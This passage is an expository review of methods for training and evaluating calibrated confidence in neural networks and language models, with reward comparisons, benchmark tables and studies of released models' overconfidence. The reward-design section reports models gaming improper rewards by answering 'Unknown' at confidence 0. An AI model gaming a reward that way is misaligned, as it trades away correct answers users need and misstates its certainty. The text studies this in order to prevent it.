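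RLCR passes this test because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at confidence 0. If the engineer multiplies the Brier term by k, a right answer at confidence 0 earns 1 − k while a wrong one still earns 0, so any k above 1 fails. With k = 2, an honest report earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better on hard questions by giving a wrong answer at confidence 0. Adding the logarithmic score to the correctness reward fails more badly, because the reward for a right answer falls toward minus infinity as confidence approaches 0. Honest answers then earn a negative reward on average when their probability of being right is below about 65%.

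Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with each reward. The table gives accuracy on DeepMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Right answer near confidence 0 | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | −1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
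| Correctness + logarithmic | −∞ | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −1 | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| RLCR | 0 | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost more than half of its right answers on the hard HotpotQA questions but only about a sixth on the easy ones, as the calculation predicts. Some of these models ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

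A reward that fails the check does not always cause visible harm. On the original HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward lowered accuracy by only one point, from 65.7% to 64.7%, so an engineer who tested it on that dataset alone could easily miss the problem. The logarithmic score becomes safe if its weight is about 0.19 and confidences cannot go below 1/203. A model trained with that weight kept its accuracy.

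The three conditions remove the incentive to give wrong answers, but training can still go badly for other reasons. One reward that satisfies all three, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, left accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems at only 33.1%.

### Turning abstention thresholds into a scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues' framework for grading abstention gives the model a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). This score equals Terven and colleagues' abstention score divided by 1 − t.

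In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first used this score directly as a reward. They put a random threshold t in each training prompt, but the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold was. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from the random thresholds. The penalty also ranges from 1 at t = 0.5 to 99 at t = 0.99.

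They then had the model state a confidence and left the decision to a simple rule, which gives the answer if c is at least t. This makes it possible to score one stated confidence against every threshold at once. With Terven and colleagues' version of the score, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t at each threshold below c, and both earn 0 above it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns c − c²/2 and a wrong one −c²/2. Doubling these gives

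1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one,

which is the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for a user whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Giving some thresholds more weight produces other proper scoring rules. If high thresholds count more, the rule penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount, so a model that cannot report its confidence perfectly should lean towards underconfidence. More weight on low thresholds has the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues trained models with eight rewards ordered by which thresholds they weight more, and the models' average overconfidence mostly followed that order. The exception was a model that often broke the required output format. An engineer can choose the weighting based on whether overconfidence or underconfidence is the more acceptable error.

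Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the equal-weight reward and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The equal-weight reward produced a higher AUROC than the correctness reward (0.902 versus 0.786), a lower smoothed ECE (0.177 versus 0.560), and slightly higher accuracy (39.5% versus 36.1%). On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the same model answered only 5.8% of questions correctly. Training reduced its calibration error on that test from 0.821 to 0.459, but it was still far too confident.

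The same study extended the method to individual steps of a solution, although the training data recorded only whether the final answer was right. Scoring the product of the steps' confidences can hide overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, a reasonable confidence for a wrong solution even though every step's confidence is too high. Scoring the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify the weakest step. This raised the AUROC for individual steps to 0.788, compared with 0.741 for the product and 0.617 before training.

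### Targets from several sampled answers

Reinforcement learning already produces several answers to each question, often eight. The fraction that are correct is a less noisy measure of the question's difficulty than a single answer's label, which marks it correct or incorrect. DCPO, which Zhengzhao Ma and colleagues introduced in 2026, scores the stated confidence against a mixture of this fraction and the answer's own label. DCPO rewards the answer and the confidence separately, so a deliberately wrong answer gets no credit for an accurate confidence.

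DCPO's penalty is the absolute difference between the confidence and the target, which is not a proper score for single labels. The mixed target only partly fixes this. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and the two parts of the target have equal weight, so the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that cannot tell which of its answers are right minimizes its average penalty by always stating 0.85, because that matches the target most often.

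With a squared penalty, the best report is the average target, which is 0.70 in this example. Mixing makes the target steadier, but it biases the report when the model can tell good answers from bad ones. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that the best report then lies between the answer's own probability of being right and the model's average on the question. With eight answers and equal weights, the best report is 77% for an answer that has a 90% chance of being right on a question where the average is 60%.

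If no program can check the answers, an engineer could use agreement among them as the training target. The engineer would sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and train the model to state each group's share of the answers. The answers are grouped by meaning so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" don't count as a disagreement. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues used such groups in 2023 to measure a model's uncertainty without asking the model to state it, and Fengfei Yu and colleagues proposed a calibration reward at the level of meaning in 2026.

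Agreement measures consistency, though, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia in eight answers out of ten, agreement gives "Sydney" a target of 80%. A checker would set a much lower target, since only two of the ten answers are right. If the reward depended only on agreement, the model could also earn the full reward by always giving the same answer with 100% confidence. It is therefore safer to use agreement only to train the confidence, and to train the answers with a different reward.

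### Confidence stuck on a few high values

Even a good reward can only act on the confidences that a model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three models before any calibration training. All three models mostly stated a few high values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of the confidences were below 50%.

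Reinforcement learning has difficulty teaching a model to state confidence values it rarely uses. Each training step pulls the model towards a value with a strength equal to the probability that the model states it, multiplied by how far its expected reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model can state 95% or 50% for an answer whose true probability is 50%, and the expected reward for stating 50% is about 0.20 higher. If the model states each value half the time, the pull towards 50% is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. If it states 50% only once in 100 times, the pull is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, which is 25 times weaker, and a group of eight samples has a 92% chance of not including 50%.

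A model can lower its calibration error by shifting among the few confidence values it states most often until its average confidence matches its average accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained models with three methods, including RLCR and DCPO, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

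Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It starts by sampling 50 responses to each training question. The target confidence for a response is

½ × (share of the 50 that are right) + ½ × z.

If the model gets a question right in 30 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target confidence of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. Across the 50 attempts, the targets average 60%, which is the model's accuracy on the question. Training on these targets also teaches the model to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

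Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 responses are right or all 50 are wrong, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Training on these targets directly would replace the existing concentration of stated confidences with one at 0 and 1. CalibSFT therefore draws the same number of responses for each target value, 349 for each of 100 values in the main experiment. It trains the model on the confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only in correct responses, so that the model isn't trained to repeat its mistakes.

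The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematical and eight general benchmarks.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
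| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.173 | 0.728 |

CalibSFT also improved the averages of the other three reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. Across all five methods, accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on the general benchmarks. The extra stage took a lot of computation, since it required about 1.8 million sampled responses.

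The supervised stage alone is not enough, because balanced sampling trains the model on far more low confidences than its accuracy justifies. After CalibSFT alone, the model got 95% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K right, but its ECE on them was 0.306, up from 0.034 before CalibSFT. RLCR training then reduced the ECE to 0.028. CalibSFT alone also made the ranking of answers worse on the general benchmarks.

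Starting from CalibSFT lowered ECE in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark. Some of the exceptions arose because ECE can be low even when a model's confidence barely separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. On DROP, a reading test, DCPO alone had an ECE of 0.023 because its confidences clustered around its accuracy of 83%, but its AUROC was only 0.59. Starting from CalibSFT raised ECE to 0.136 and AUROC to 0.76.

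Coarse output formats limited the benefit. With CalibSFT followed by RLCR, ECE on mathematics was 0.159 when the model chose between "low", "medium" and "high", 0.141 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.086 with percentages in steps of one. In the three-word format, "high" counted as 75%, so the model could not be calibrated on problems that it nearly always solved.

### Reading the confidence from two tokens

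Fan and colleagues avoid sampling the confidence altogether. Their method, CREDO, adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of the possible errors, a program reads the probabilities of the two tokens and computes

c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

If "high" has a probability of 0.6 and "low" 0.2, the confidence is 75%. This number can take any value between 0 and 1 and is always the same for the same text. A model that writes out its confidence may state 60% on one run and 80% on the next. That variation worsens the Brier score by 0.01 compared with always stating 70%.

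CREDO's other advantage is that its confidence is a smooth function of the weights, so training can directly minimize the squared difference from the target, as in an ordinary prediction network. When a model writes its confidence as a number, it samples that number from its tokens, and training can only make good choices more frequent. If CREDO's confidence is 95% and the target is 50%, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference between the tokens' raw scores is 0.043, so training can lower the confidence without the model first stating 50% by chance. An extreme starting confidence would still slow training, because the slope falls to 0.001 at 99.9%.

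The confidence target is the average of the answer's label and the accuracy of the group of eight answers. CREDO also uses the confidence when training the model to answer, giving more weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes than to results the model predicted.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on mathematics and on programming. The table gives averages over three runs. In the row for averaged digits, a program computes the confidence from the probabilities of all the digits the DCPO model could have written, with no further training.

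| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, code | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| DCPO, averaged digits | 72.2% | 0.188 | 0.858 | 57.6% | 0.152 | 0.849 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

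On code, averaging the digits brought the DCPO model's AUROC level with CREDO's, so the model already had information that was being lost in sampling. Averaging did not fix the calibration. CREDO also gives a user more confidence thresholds to choose from, with 372 on mathematics and 932 on code, compared with 15 and 12 for RLCR.

Fan and colleagues removed or replaced parts of CREDO to find the source of its gains, running each variant once. When they kept the two tokens but trained them only through a reward, ECE on mathematics rose from 0.094 to 0.262. When they kept the direct loss but computed the confidence from digit probabilities instead of the two tokens, ECE rose to 0.251 and AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.671. The method therefore needs both the tokens and the direct loss. Without the extra weight on surprising results, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% on mathematics and from 61.4%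 to 57.2% on code, so CREDO's lead in accuracy over DCPO seems to depend on this weighting. A simple add-on that learned to predict correctness without influencing the answers came close to the full method on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.106 compared with 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.902 compared with 0.933.

Neither the CREDO paper nor the CalibSFT paper tests the other's method, but both report results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The table compares the two methods on three of these four tests.

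| Test | ECE, CalibSFT then RLCR | ECE, CREDO | AUROC, CalibSFT then RLCR | AUROC, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.899 | 0.926 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.098 | 0.128 | 0.924 | 0.961 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.120 | 0.171 | 0.925 | 0.968 |

CREDO ranked answers better on these three tests and CalibSFT was better calibrated, although CREDO had a slightly lower ECE on AIME 2025 (0.129 against 0.143). The differences are modest, the prompts and sampling settings also differed, and each year's AIME set has only 30 problems. In practice, CREDO requires access to the probabilities of two particular tokens, while anyone who can read the answer can also read a confidence written as text.

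### The choices in order

1. The engineer first chooses the output format. Percentages in steps of one suit a confidence that people will read, and a pair of reserved tokens suits a system that can read probabilities. If many right and wrong answers share exactly the same confidence, the format may be too coarse. To check, the engineer can recompute the confidence from the digit probabilities. If AUROC jumps, the model had more information than the written numbers conveyed.
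2. Next comes the target. The answer's own label is unbiased but noisy, and mixing in the accuracy of several samples makes it steadier. Too much mixing shows up when the confidence differs between questions but barely differs between right and wrong answers to the same question. If the target is agreement, the warning sign is high confidence in a mistake that the model repeats.
3. The reward should combine correctness with a proper score and pass Tan and colleagues' check at confidence 0. If a model is gaming it, accuracy falls most on hard questions while calibration improves, and answers such as "Unknown" appear with a confidence of 0. The engineer should therefore compare accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a model trained only for correctness.
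4. Before reinforcement learning starts, the engineer should look at which confidences the model already states. If nearly all are high, a supervised stage with balanced targets can spread them out. A bad starting distribution shows itself during training when ECE falls, AUROC stays flat or drops, and each group of samples contains only a few different values. If the supervised stage was too strong, the model will be underconfident on easy questions, and reinforcement learning has to correct it.

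## Testing whether the reports are right

A good training score shows only that the loss or reward worked on the training data, so an engineer has to test a network's reported uncertainty on other data before relying on it. The tests check different things, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

### Held-out data

The basic test measures calibration and discrimination on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that this test needs only a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether it is right. Most benchmarks for mathematics, programming and short factual questions can already supply both. Open-ended writing is harder to test because many answers can be acceptable.

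The tester also has to choose whether to measure the confidence a language model states in writing, such as a percentage, or the probabilities it assigns to its own words. Either can be well calibrated when the other is not, and most users see only what the model writes.

Calibration tests need many answers. If a bin holds ten answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points on average, just by chance. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 100 questions in ten such bins would therefore have an ECE near 0.10. With 10,000 questions, the ECE would be about 0.01.

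### Selective answering

To test selective answering, researchers rank a model's answers by confidence, drop the least confident ones and measure the accuracy of the rest. Plotting this accuracy against the share of answers dropped gives an accuracy–rejection curve.

The network from the first section gets 70 of 100 questions right. One of its reports gives 0.9 confidence to 70 answers, 63 of them right, and 0.233 to the other 30. Dropping the 30 low-confidence answers raises accuracy from 70% to 90%. A perfect ranking would raise it to 100%, while the constant report, which gives every answer the same confidence, would leave it at about 70%.

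The curve depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence, so the overconfident report, which assigns 0.99 and 0.6 to the same answers, has the same curve. The ranking is all that matters to a user who can check a fixed share of answers by hand. But a user who accepts only answers with at least 95% confidence also needs the confidence values to be accurate. With the overconfident report, that user would accept 70 answers, of which only 90% are right.

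When a system passes on the questions it drops, the benefit also depends on who or what receives them. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models that judge whether a text contains a particular kind of error. The strongest model judged every text, then passed the cases it was least confident about to a weaker model, which could pass some on again.

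For factual contradictions, fabrications and claims that a source does not support, accuracy was highest when the strongest model handed 20–30% of its cases to weaker models. This raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on texts with and without the error, by 1.9 to 3.3 points. Handing cases over never helped with contradictions within a text, because the weaker models did no better on the hard cases.

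### Shifted data and unfamiliar inputs

Held-out tests are a poor measure of calibration on rare or unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a test has 9,900 familiar inputs, on which a network is perfectly calibrated, and 100 unfamiliar ones, on which it reports 95% confidence but is right half the time. The unfamiliar inputs add at most 0.0045 to the expected calibration error (ECE).

Tests under shifted data deliberately change the inputs and check whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Postels and colleagues, for example, used blurred photographs and simulated rain. Detection tests use inputs of an entirely different kind. These inputs may have no right answer, so the tests check only whether uncertainty is higher than usual.

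*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on three synthetic datasets with two classes. Four used neural networks (two kinds of ensemble, evidential learning and dropout sampling). All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four neural methods was consistently uncertain about inputs far from the training data. These results are a reason to be cautious about relying on held-out calibration, though three datasets are too few to rank the methods.

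Grefsrud and colleagues also argue that calibration and caution conflict when data are scarce. If a coin lands heads on its only toss, the observed share of heads is 100%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the coin's true probability on average over repeated experiments, but it implies certainty after one toss. Assuming at the start that every probability is equally plausible gives a more cautious estimate of 2/3, but this method is biased for most individual coins.

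The conflict comes from their definition of calibration, which requires an unbiased estimate for each input. Calibration usually means averaging over inputs. If many coins have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, those that land heads on the first flip will land heads on the second two times out of three, so the cautious estimate of two-thirds is calibrated in the usual sense.

### A benchmark with known uncertainty

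All these tests compare uncertainty with proxies such as errors or novelty. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* compares it with the true uncertainty, which the researchers know because they generated the outcomes. They kept the inputs from 13 real data tables but replaced the recorded outcomes. For each task, they drew a random function from a known distribution, computed its value at every input and added noise of known variance. They could then work out which functions were still plausible given the training data.

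Their definition of uncertainty at an input is the network's expected loss there, averaged over the functions that are still plausible. With squared error, this equals

noise variance + variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − their mean)².

The noise variance is the aleatoric part of the expected squared error, and the rest is epistemic. Suppose that after four thermometer readings, the plausible temperatures for a square have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.0099, but a network predicts 1.3. Its epistemic uncertainty is the variance plus the squared difference between 1.3 and 1.0, which is 0.0099 + 0.09, or about 0.1.

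Other definitions leave out part of this. The variance of the plausible functions is only 0.0099, so it doesn't reflect how poor the prediction is. Excess risk, the target of DEUP, compares the prediction with the one true temperature. If the true temperature happens to match the prediction of 1.3, the excess risk is zero, even though the readings gave no reason to expect that value.

The functions came from three families: Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small Bayesian neural networks. Combining these with the 13 datasets, four kinds of noise and two patterns of training coverage gave 312 tasks, and the researchers ran each with 10 random seeds. They tested 17 methods, including Gaussian processes, tree ensembles, network ensembles, dropout sampling, DEUP and evidential regression. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its estimates and the true values, where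 1 means the inputs are in exactly the right order.

The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The top two methods on both were a variational latent Gaussian process, which is fitted by approximation, and a version of SNGP that also estimates how the noise varies between inputs. DEUP and evidential regression came last.

Methods did better when the true functions resembled the ones they assumed. This could have favoured the two best methods, since both use Gaussian processes, but the best and worst methods were the same for all three families of functions.

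Every method's epistemic estimates matched the variance of the plausible functions better than they matched the full epistemic uncertainty. The estimates therefore tended to miss errors in the method's own predictions. They also matched excess risk poorly. DEUP is designed to estimate excess risk, so its different target does not explain its low rank.

The benchmark also allows a fairer check of whether methods confuse aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The true values are themselves correlated, at 0.42 when the variance of the plausible functions serves as the epistemic part, so a correlation between a method's two estimates need not be a sign of confusion, though critics have treated it as one. Noisier readings give a model less information, which leaves more epistemic uncertainty. With four readings in a square and a prior variance of 1, for example, the epistemic variance is 0.0099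 if the noise variance is 0.04, but 0.2 if the noise variance is 1.

The correlations for the SNGP version (0.46) and the ensemble (0.36) were close to this standard. Evidential regression's two estimates had a correlation of 0.57, and those of one tree-based method had a correlation of 1.00, meaning they always ranked the inputs identically. But a realistic correlation does not make the estimates accurate, and the methods with the least excess correlation did not track the true uncertainty best.

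### Why spectral normalization helped

The researchers retrained eight neural methods with spectral normalization. Four of these estimate epistemic uncertainty from the features of a single network, and their estimates' correlation with the true value rose by 0.10 to 0.11. Ensembles and dropout sampling, which rely on disagreement between predictions, did not improve.

Spectral normalization limits the weights as well as preserving distances. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a control with strong weight decay, which limits the weights but barely affected distances. Weight decay produced at most half of the gain. For two methods that fit a bell curve around the trained weights, the gain also grew with the depth of the network, as one would expect if deeper networks distort distances more. These results are better evidence that preserving distances helps than the earlier experiments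 gave. The inputs here are rows of measurements, and distances between them may be more meaningful than distances between the rotated digits on which Postels and colleagues found no reliable benefit.

The SNGP version had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on learned features but does not constrain them. The two methods also build their Gaussian processes differently, so spectral normalization may not explain the whole gap.

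### Red wine and white wine

The researchers examined whether detection tests can substitute for direct measurement. They trained each method on chemical measurements of white wines, then used its epistemic uncertainty to distinguish red wines from new white ones. They also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the training data, accounting for correlations between the measurements. This simple distance had an AUROC of 0.98.

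They then selected red and white wines at matching distances from the training data. The reds still had unusual combinations of measurements, and a classifier trained on both kinds could still tell reds from whites. The table gives the AUROC for both versions of the test.

| Method | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
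| SNGP version | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| DEUP | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| Evidential regression | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On all the wines, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark. After matching, the two rankings had little or no relation, and the ensemble came first. The methods that led the benchmark reported barely more uncertainty for the matched reds than for the whites, although the true uncertainty was higher for the reds. A detection test therefore measures how well a method picks up one kind of difference, and the method that ranks first on one set of unfamiliar inputs can fall behind others on a different set.

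The benchmark covers only predicting quantities from tables of data, using small networks with at most four residual blocks, so the results may not carry over to image classifiers or language models. The true uncertainty also depends on which functions the researchers considered plausible in advance. The score depends only on the order of the estimates, so making them all ten times too small would not lower it.

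### Calibration of second-order distributions

*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test of second-order distributions that needs no synthetic outcomes. It applies to tasks with two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Hoarau groups inputs by the whole distribution that the network reports, whereas ordinary calibration groups them by the reported probability. He calls the network epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the share of inputs with label 1 equals the mean of the distribution.

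This is a stricter requirement. The earlier medical classifier is calibrated overall, even though it gives 0.7 to two groups with true rates of 90% and 50%. It would fail this test if it reported a narrow distribution around 0.7 for one group and a wide one for the other.

Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. Let r be the share of label 1 in a group, and let φ be a probability drawn at random from the reported distribution, which has mean m and variance v. The condition is that the average of (φ − r)² must equal v. Hoarau interprets this as a check that the reported uncertainty matches the actual spread of predictions around the truth. But

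average of (φ − r)² = v + (m − r)²,

so the condition holds whenever m equals r, whatever the value of v. The test can show that the mean is wrong for inputs with a certain reported spread, but it cannot show that the spread itself is wrong.

Suppose half of a set of identical-looking coins always land heads and half always land tails. A network that reports exactly 0.5 for every coin, with no spread, passes Hoarau's test because that test uses only one label per input. The pair test of Johnson and colleagues would catch the mistake.

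To measure the error, Hoarau sorts inputs into bins with similar distributions and averages the absolute difference between the two sides of the variance condition. For an ensemble, two inputs belong in the same bin only if each member gives similar predictions for both. With five members, dividing each member's predictions into ten intervals creates 100,000 possible bins, most of them empty, so clustering the predictions is more practical.

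On a simple synthetic dataset, the error of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50. Bayesian logistic regression, which separates classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfectly calibrated on this dataset because a straight boundary suited the data. On CIFAR-10, it was among the worst methods, while dropout sampling did well.

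### What companies report about their language models

Developers of language models rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the review as an illustration, so it may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI did publish calibration results in its earlier report on GPT-4, including how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected calibration.

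Anthropic writes that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A lower threshold for answering would have this effect even if Mythos 5.1 were as good as Mythos 5 at recognizing its mistakes, so the comparison does not show whether its confidence became less accurate.

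Independent researchers tested several released models in 2026, but none of the studies below covers the newest models from the end of that year. The companies have published little about how they train these models, and it is not known whether they reward them for accurate confidence. The results therefore show how particular models did on particular tasks, not how well any one training method works.

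### Forecasting success on open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis and state its chance of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 of the conjectures because eight were already solved, two had faulty wording that made them easy to answer, and three were not clear true-or-false questions.

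Of the remaining 87 conjectures, the model settled nine, or 10.3%. Its average stated probability was 61.7%.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time or the 0.093 by stating 10%. Its ranking of the conjectures was much better than its stated probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more (24%), but only five of the other 70 (7%), so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the highest-rated ones.

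With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10. The successes were also not fully independent, because the same argument settled some closely linked conjectures.

How the model chose the conjectures probably exaggerates its overconfidence. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of problems that it rates above 50% will include many that it rates too highly. The study cannot show how the model would have rated problems it considered hard. But selection is unlikely to account for a 51-point gap, and Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible plan for a full proof.

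### Answering questions from documents

While these forecasts came before the work, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested the confidence that models state in finished answers. Six models searched a folder of synthetic financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. The folder held only the relevant documents in one condition and also held many irrelevant ones in the other.

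GPT-5.6 Sol's reported confidence was at least 90% for all 123 of its answers in the easier condition. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Fable 5's reported confidence varied more. The table shows Fable 5's results in the harder condition, where 118 of its answers included a numerical confidence.

| Fable 5's stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
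|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 6 | 42.5% | 17% |
| 60–79% | 5 | 72.0% | 100% |
| 80–89% | 26 | 85.4% | 65% |
| 90–100% | 81 | 93.5% | 89% |

In the harder condition, when the six models gave a wrong answer and stated their confidence in it, that confidence was at least 80% in 72% of cases. None of them declined to answer, but the study gave no credit for declining.

The size of this overconfidence depends on the grading. The automatic grader sometimes marked a right answer wrong because of its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed 46 grades from wrong to right, about 3% of the total. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence fell from 72% to about 50%. If the corrections were spread evenly over the models, they would close only a small part of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gap. The three attempts at each question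 are also not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 41 than to 123.

### Portraits and handwriting

Two other studies found the same models much less overconfident. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 portraits, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or made by AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy of 92.8%, and Fable 5's was 5.7 points below its accuracy of 88.6%. Both were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by an average of 8.5 and 9.3 points respectively. Most models from a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points.

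A model can have an average gap near zero without being calibrated, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. The accuracy figure also gives real photographs half the weight, although they were a third of the images. If the average confidence weights every image equally, it should be compared with the share of all images answered correctly, which would make GPT-5.6 Sol about 2 points overconfident and Fable 5 about 9.5 points underconfident.

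Each model saw four labelled examples before the test, and the choice of examples affected the results. With one other set, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 84.5%, so the near-perfect match in the main run may be partly due to luck.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three short texts to the ages and sexes of their writers. Fable 5 was right 94% of the time over 36 sessions, with an average confidence of 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time over 40 sessions, with an average confidence of 64%. The least accurate model, DeepSeek V4, was right 23% of the time, with an average confidence of 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Lee chose texts that defy stereotypes, and three texts are too few to estimate calibration in general.

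The table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for the two models that appear in several of these studies. The figure for the conjectures comes from the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Task | Sample | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI portraits | 198 images | 0 | −6 |
| Matching texts to writers | 3 texts, repeated | +1 | −27 |
| Questions, relevant documents only | 41, three times each | +16 | +2 |
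| Questions, all documents | 41, three times each | +19 | +8 |
| Settling conjectures | 87 conjectures | +51 | not tested |

Each model was overconfident in some studies but not in others, though Fable 5's confidence was lower relative to its accuracy than GPT-5.6 Sol's in all four comparisons. The tasks differ in difficulty, grading and prompts, so the table cannot show which of these caused the differences between rows.

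### Judging the errors of other models

In the largest of the studies, Liu and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same task as the small judging models, with 9,852 items from six datasets. Sol wrote its own probabilities, while Luna chose between fixed labels and returned a probability for each.

| Model | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Decisions at 90% or more | Errors at 90% or more |
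|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.157 | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.18 | 0.187 | 65% | 47% |

The last column is the share of each model's errors made with at least 90% confidence. A user who checked only the decisions below that level would miss 69% of GPT-6 Sol's errors. Four small judging models from other companies were less overconfident, with gaps of 0.04 to 0.12, but GPT-6 Sol was more accurate than any of them on four of the five kinds of error.

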